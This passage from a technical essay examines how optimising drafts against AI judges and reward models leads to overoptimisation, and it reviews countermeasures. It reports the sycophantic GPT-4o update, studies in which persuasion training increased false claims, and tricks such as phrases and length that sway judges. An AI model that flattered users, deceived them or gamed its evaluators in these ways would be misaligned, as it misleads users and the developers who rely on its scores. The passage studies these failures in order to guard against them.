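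Raychev and colleagues also asked a different language model to compare the best stories from two of the settings. The gold ratings had put the verdict-only judges' stories ahead by 135 and 269 points, which implies win rates of about 69% and 82%. The second judge preferred them in 17 of 40 and 25 of 40 comparisons, or 52.5% overall (95% interval 42% to 63%). The researchers call this inconclusive about which type of judge is better. It suggests the gold ratings exaggerated the difference, but the second judge used other criteria, and nobody knows whether its preferences or the gold ratings were closer to readers' opinions.

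Counting repeated opening lines is a simpler check that needs no judge. In one of those settings, 94% of the stories in the highest-rated sample from the model trained with the verdict-only judge began with the same line. A reader of the whole collection would notice this at once. Pairwise verdicts can't measure variety across candidates, however accurate the judge is, because the judge sees only two stories at a time.

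### When people agree with the judge

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used honesty as the outside measure. Two open language models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A third model played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between two versions of each message. One method trained Qwen and Llama on the versions that most of the audience preferred, and a second also trained them to predict the audience's comments. Another language model then checked the messages for false or harmful content, and human evaluators validated the checker's accuracy.

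The paper's abstract combines figures from different runs for sales and elections, but the table gives matched figures for the second method. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the untrained model. The last two columns give the share of messages with false claims.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
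| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False claims increased in five of the six rows. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 to 49 in a test set of 1,024. The increase for sales was only three or four pitches in each case, so the paper's large percentage increases there are based on very few examples. Llama's posts became more popular with the audience and contained fewer false claims, so greater appeal does not always come with more false claims.

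El and Zou also showed people pairs of Llama's sales pitches and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. The judge therefore predicted people's choices very well, with no sign of extrapolation error. The training worked if the designer only wants pitches that sell. If the designer also wants them to be true, both the simulated audience and the real people have judge error, because neither reliably rejects false claims. Misleading claims can't explain most of the gain in sales, though, because the win rate rose six points while only three more pitches in a thousand were misleading.

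*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports a larger gain that people confirmed, from training a 4-billion-parameter model to write fiction. The training used lists of criteria to score the stories. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This is good evidence that optimising an automatic judge's scores can improve writing that has no answer key. The comparison covers only the start and end of training, so it can't show whether quality peaked earlier or would have fallen with more training.

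### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the votes probably made the problem worse. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

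This looks like judge error. A user may like a flattering answer right after reading it, even if it leads to a bad decision a week later.

OpenAI's tests before release had mostly looked good. In a small user trial, measures such as votes, direct comparisons between answers and usage patterns suggested that people liked the new version. But the trial relied on much the same judge as the new reward, so it was unlikely to expose that judge's bias. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

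This case tells us less than the experiments do about the size of the gap and its cause. OpenAI published no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, and it changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. The votes rated single answers instead of pairs, and OpenAI does not explain how it converted them into a reward. A reward model trained on the votes could have added extrapolation error by overvaluing kinds of flattery that users had never rated, but we can't check this from the published account.

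## Which countermeasures carry over

Many of the methods developers use to limit the damage from optimising a reward model also work for Elo ratings, because they change the verdicts, the fit or the strength of selection, and none of these requires a neural network. However, most countermeasures act on only one kind of error.

### More matches for the leaders

Finding the best draft does not require accurate ratings for the worst ones. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) studies how to find the top k of n candidates with as few matches as possible. The answer is wrong only if the ratings reverse at least one pair made up of a candidate in the true top k and one outside it. There are k(n − k) such pairs, so in a search for the best of 100 drafts, only 99 of the 4,950 pairs can cause a mistake. The algorithm repeatedly identifies which of these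 pairs are most uncertain given the results so far and chooses matches to resolve them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the expected number of matches approaches the theoretical minimum as the permitted chance of error shrinks to zero. This guarantee is less informative for a developer who would accept a 10% chance of error.

Simpler schedules also save matches. *SABER-Math* (2026), a benchmark for mathematical search, pairs candidates at random in the first round and then gives each one a new opponent with a similar number of wins. Its 20 rounds would take 1,000 matches for 100 candidates, instead of 4,950 for every pair. Mid-ranked candidates play as many matches as the leaders, which suits a benchmark that needs every score but wastes matches when only the winner matters. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) describes a tournament that arranges n candidates in a random ring, matches neighbours,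 and then uses the k leaders as reference opponents, so the number of matches grows with n × k instead of n².

### Correcting for luck

A developer can use each rating's margin of error to make it harder for drafts with few matches to win by luck. Ordinary Elo updates do not produce a margin of error, but fitting the ratings to all the matches does. After m matches against well-measured opponents of similar strength, a fitted rating has a standard error of about 347/√m points.

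Suppose draft A has a rating of 1200 after 16 matches and draft B has 1150 after 100. Their standard errors are about 87 and 35 points. A *lower confidence bound* subtracts a multiple of the standard error from each rating. With a multiple of two, A drops to about 1026 and B to about 1081, so B ranks above A.

Shrinkage, a gentler correction, pulls each rating towards the pool's average and pulls noisier ratings more strongly. If true ratings in the pool average 1000 with a standard deviation of 100, the best estimates are about 1114 for A and 1134 for B. The penalties in Kargi and Salinas's fit and in Duel-Evolve have this effect. Choosing the highest shrunken rating maximises the expected latent score if the assumptions hold. Choosing by a lower confidence bound reduces the risk of a bad choice but lowers that expected score somewhat. Neither correction has much effect on which draft wins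 if all drafts have played the same number of matches, because their margins of error are then similar.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested corrections of this kind in searches that scored candidates on test questions instead of judged matches. Small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time, and the system kept the best version if it beat the current one. With 16 questions for selection, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 percentage points above its accuracy on 600 held-out questions, and with 256 the excess fell to 1 to 5 points. In a separate analysis with 16 questions, shrinkage brought the winners' average advantage from 5.0 points too high to within 0.6 points of the held-out figure.

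However, better estimates did not lead to better choices. The researchers tried one rule that required the shrunken gain to be positive and another that confirmed each winner on separate questions. Over whole runs, neither beat keeping the top scorer. Using more questions for selection improved final accuracy on a question-classification task, but not on maths problems. A judged tournament has a similar statistical structure, so these corrections may improve the accuracy of reported gains more than the quality of the winning draft.

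### Unusual candidates and fresh verdicts

Reward models can use a lower confidence bound too, but their uncertainty comes from a different source. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network predicts badly when a response is unusual, so they subtracted a multiple of its prediction error from the reward. They tested this by selecting the best of up to 512 answers to maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. With the reward model alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. With the penalty, accuracy with 512 answers was 81.1%.

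The penalty alone reached 80.3%, so typical answers were correct nearly as often as those the combined score selected. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning problems, the penalty alone scored 22.1%, the combination 11.0%, and the reward model alone 1.7%. This is strong evidence that the reward model overrated unusual answers, but the penalty would also reject an unusual answer that was correct.

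A rating's standard error cannot play the same role, because it depends on the number of matches, not on how strange the draft is. The 40-clause letter would have a small standard error after 100 matches. Someone running a tournament could still apply the idea by measuring how unusual each draft is and sending the strangest to a more careful judge.

Collecting verdicts on the current candidates addresses extrapolation error more directly, and a tournament does this anyway. *OpenDeepThink* (2026), a method for improving answers to programming problems, compares each candidate with four others in every generation and fits Bradley-Terry scores to that generation's matches. Using only one generation's matches increases estimation error. Four matches leave a standard error of at least 174 points, so it makes little sense to discard old verdicts on candidates that carry over unchanged. Fresh verdicts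 also don't help if the judge misjudges unusual answers, as the small judges trained by Liu, Yu and colleagues did.

### Several judges

If judges make different mistakes, averaging their verdicts should cancel some of the mistakes. In an Elo system, the score s can be the share of the panel that votes for a candidate, so a two-to-one vote gives 0.67 instead of 1. Reward-model developers average the scores of several networks for the same reason.

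*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) summarises the early work on ensembles of reward models. Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. found that these ensembles often reduce overoptimization. Eisenstein et al. also found that ensembles do not eliminate it, because the members share some errors. Their ensembles worked better when the members differed before reward-model training than when they differed only in that training.

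If J judges have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, their average has an error variance of

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

The first part vanishes as the panel grows, but the second approaches ρσ². Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each. Those ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. If a panel like this judged the thousand drafts described earlier, with unlimited matches, the winner's true quality would average 3.03, compared with 2.65 for one judge, 3.16 for ten independent judges, and 3.24 for a perfect judge. Adding more judges with the same correlation would raise the average to at most 3.09.

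Stronger judges share more of their errors. The table gives Hossain and colleagues' results on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test set in which the better response is known.

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Equivalent independent judges | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | 5 | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 87% | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
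| All six Gemini, GPT, Claude and Grok models | 6 | 89% | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Those six and the five open-weight models | 11 | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The eleven-judge panel had the most independent information but was less accurate than the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, it was the most accurate panel, at 71.3%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) is less favourable to panels. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. On the main dataset, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges and was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed on the main dataset, they were right 90.9% of the time, although nine equally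 accurate but independent judges would almost never agree on a wrong answer. However, a developer needs trusted examples to identify the best judge. Without them, using a panel at least avoids relying on the worst judge alone.

Afrin and Shihab had five reward models and judges choose among 32 answers to each maths problem, all written by a very small language model. Averaging their scores led to a correct choice on 10.0% of problems, although at least one answer was correct on 37%. Panels of five chose correctly 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was reliably better than the plain average.

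The choice of rule for combining votes can matter more when a trick works on only one judge. Suppose a phrase always wins the vote of one judge out of three, while the other two vote independently and at random between equally good drafts. If each match is scored by the share of votes, the phrase gets an average score of two thirds, an advantage of about 120 Elo points. Under a majority vote, it wins three quarters of its matches, an advantage of about 191 points. Fitting a separate rating for each judge and ranking drafts by their lowest rating removes nearly all of this advantage. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the same principle to DPO by taking the lowest of several reward estimates. Using the lowest rating does not help if the phrase works on every judge.

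If all members of a panel share an error, their disagreements cannot reveal it, just as one judge's verdicts cannot reveal its own bias. Developers should not count ten votes on one pair as ten separate matches. Doing so would make the standard errors about 1.7 times too small, given the correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured. In one category of RewardBench, counting votes separately produced a statistically significant result that disappeared under the correct test in 28% of samples.

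### A judge that selection never uses

A *held-out judge* grades candidates but doesn't affect which ones the search keeps. When its ratings stop rising, the developer can end the search or return to an earlier candidate. In Raychev and colleagues' clearest example of decline, stopping at the peak would have avoided a drop of about 300 points.

A held-out judge from another company may still have shared weaknesses. On RewardBench, Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 among Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. A weaker judge could therefore be a useful check on a stronger one, although its verdicts are noisier and it has its own biases.

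*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that language-model judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge or instruction following, so a test with known answers is valuable where one exists. The test needs enough questions to give a precise estimate. Hu and Tang found that 64 questions never used for selection removed the average bias from a search's reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 percentage points. Checking the test after every generation and keeping the best result makes the test part of the selection, so a final claim needs another set of questions.

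Human ratings can provide the outside standard for a whole leaderboard. Kargi and Salinas compared their judged Elo ratings with ratings from human votes. The average difference was 28 to 63 points, depending on the judge, mostly because the judged ratings were too spread out. They then replaced each win or loss with a probability based on how strongly the judge preferred one answer, so that a narrow preference sets s to 0.6 in the Elo update instead of 1. This reduced the average difference to 17.9 points. They also used the remaining differences to build margins of error that include disagreement between the judge and people. Those margins rely on a new model resembling the 55 used for calibration, and a model optimised to score well with the judge may not.

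### Extra terms for length and style

If the developer can name the judge's bias, the regression can estimate it. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four style features to the leaderboard's Bradley-Terry model: length and the numbers of headers, bold phrases and lists. The model becomes

P(i beats j) = σ(θ_i − θ_j + γ_1 z_1 + γ_2 z_2 + γ_3 z_3 + γ_4 z_4)

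Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature. For length,

z_1 = (length_i − length_j) / (length_i + length_j)

Each coefficient γ measures how much its feature affects votes, and θ is the model's strength after those effects are removed. If γ_1 were 1, a 300-word answer would gain 0.2, or about 35 Elo points, over a 200-word one. Length mattered most. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

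The same terms fit into Elo updates. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, derive online updates for contests in which several components contribute to each side's strength. Applied to a style feature, the gradient step is

γ ← γ + η(s − p)z

The ratings change by K(s − p) as before, with the style terms included in p.

The adjustment works for chatbots because each one writes answers of many lengths. A single letter has only one length, so its rating and its length bonus always appear together. Raising γ_1 and lowering the ratings of long letters would leave the predictions almost unchanged, so the matches provide little evidence about whether long letters win because of their length or their quality. A penalty on the ratings would attribute to length whatever length can explain, but the result would then depend on the assumption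 that long letters are no better on average.

That assumption is doubtful even for chatbots. Li and colleagues point out that writing out the reasoning can make an answer longer and more accurate. The length coefficient then absorbs some real quality, and the adjustment penalises models for being thorough. The adjustment also misses any feature left out of the regression. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emojis and emotional tone, and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in rank. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another leaderboard that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. A developer who knows which features are adjusted for can still optimise for a different one, such as a confident tone.

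*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows this limit in reward models. The paper tests ODIN, which learns separate scores for quality and length, on prompts unlike its training data. ODIN's gold score rose modestly under best-of-n but fell during reinforcement learning. A model that also learned to predict attributes such as correctness and verbosity did better in both tests.

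The counterpart in a tournament is a separate rating for each quality. *Style Over Substance* (2025) proposes this and reports that it improved language-model judges' evaluations, especially of factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowd workers' evaluations. Someone must still decide how much weight to give accuracy relative to, say, clarity.

### Less selection

In reinforcement learning, developers usually limit how far the trained model can move from the original one. They maximise

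average reward − λ × KL divergence

where a larger λ keeps the model closer to its starting point. The penalty limits exploitation of every kind of error, including those nobody has noticed, but it also limits real improvement, as Raychev and colleagues found. Aouad and colleagues' theory suggests allowing more divergence as the number of comparisons grows, but only in step with its logarithm.

Evolutionary search has no explicit KL penalty, but one can calculate the selection pressure from its selection rule. Keeping the best of ten drafts adds a KL divergence of log 10 − 0.9, or 1.40. If each generation consists of ten rewrites of the last winner, ten generations add at most 14.0, relative to rewriting a randomly chosen draft each time. A single round of best-of-n would need about 3.4 million drafts to reach 14.0, although the search has written only 100. This upper limit covers only the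 effect of selection on the final draft, not changes made by rewriting drafts to answer the judge's criticisms.

A developer can reduce the pressure by running fewer generations or selecting less strongly in each one. Stopping after five generations halves the limit to 7.0. Picking the parent at random from the top half of each generation adds at most 0.69 each time, which gives about the same limit over ten generations. OpenDeepThink selects even more weakly, dropping the bottom quarter of candidates, rewriting the rest, and keeping the top quarter unchanged as well. This adds about 0.35 per generation, so four generations apply about as much pressure as choosing the best of ten once.

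Weaker selection helps most against rare tricks such as the irresistible phrase, which a small pool will probably not contain. It does little about a common bias such as a preference for length, which affects the choice between any two drafts.

### Dropping the single scale

Some methods avoid the Bradley-Terry assumption. A *general preference model* takes two responses and predicts which one the judge would prefer, without scoring each response separately, so it can represent cyclic preferences. Cyclic preferences have no highest-scoring response, so the training goal must change too. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy (a probability distribution over responses) that no other policy beats more than half the time.

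For the three letters in the earlier cycle, that policy chooses each one a third of the time. Adding a copy of A only splits A's third between the two copies, whereas in an Elo table the copy moved C to the top and B to the bottom. In the example with five voters, the policy always chooses C, the Condorcet winner. A tournament could apply the same rule to its table of win rates instead of fitting ratings. It would need more matches, because the rule requires a reliable win rate for every pair that matters. A developer who has to send one letter also may not want to choose it at random.

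These methods don't correct judge error and can amplify its effect. The judge who likes length gives letter B an Elo lead of only 17 points over the better letter A, but a Nash policy choosing between the two without a KL penalty would pick B every time.
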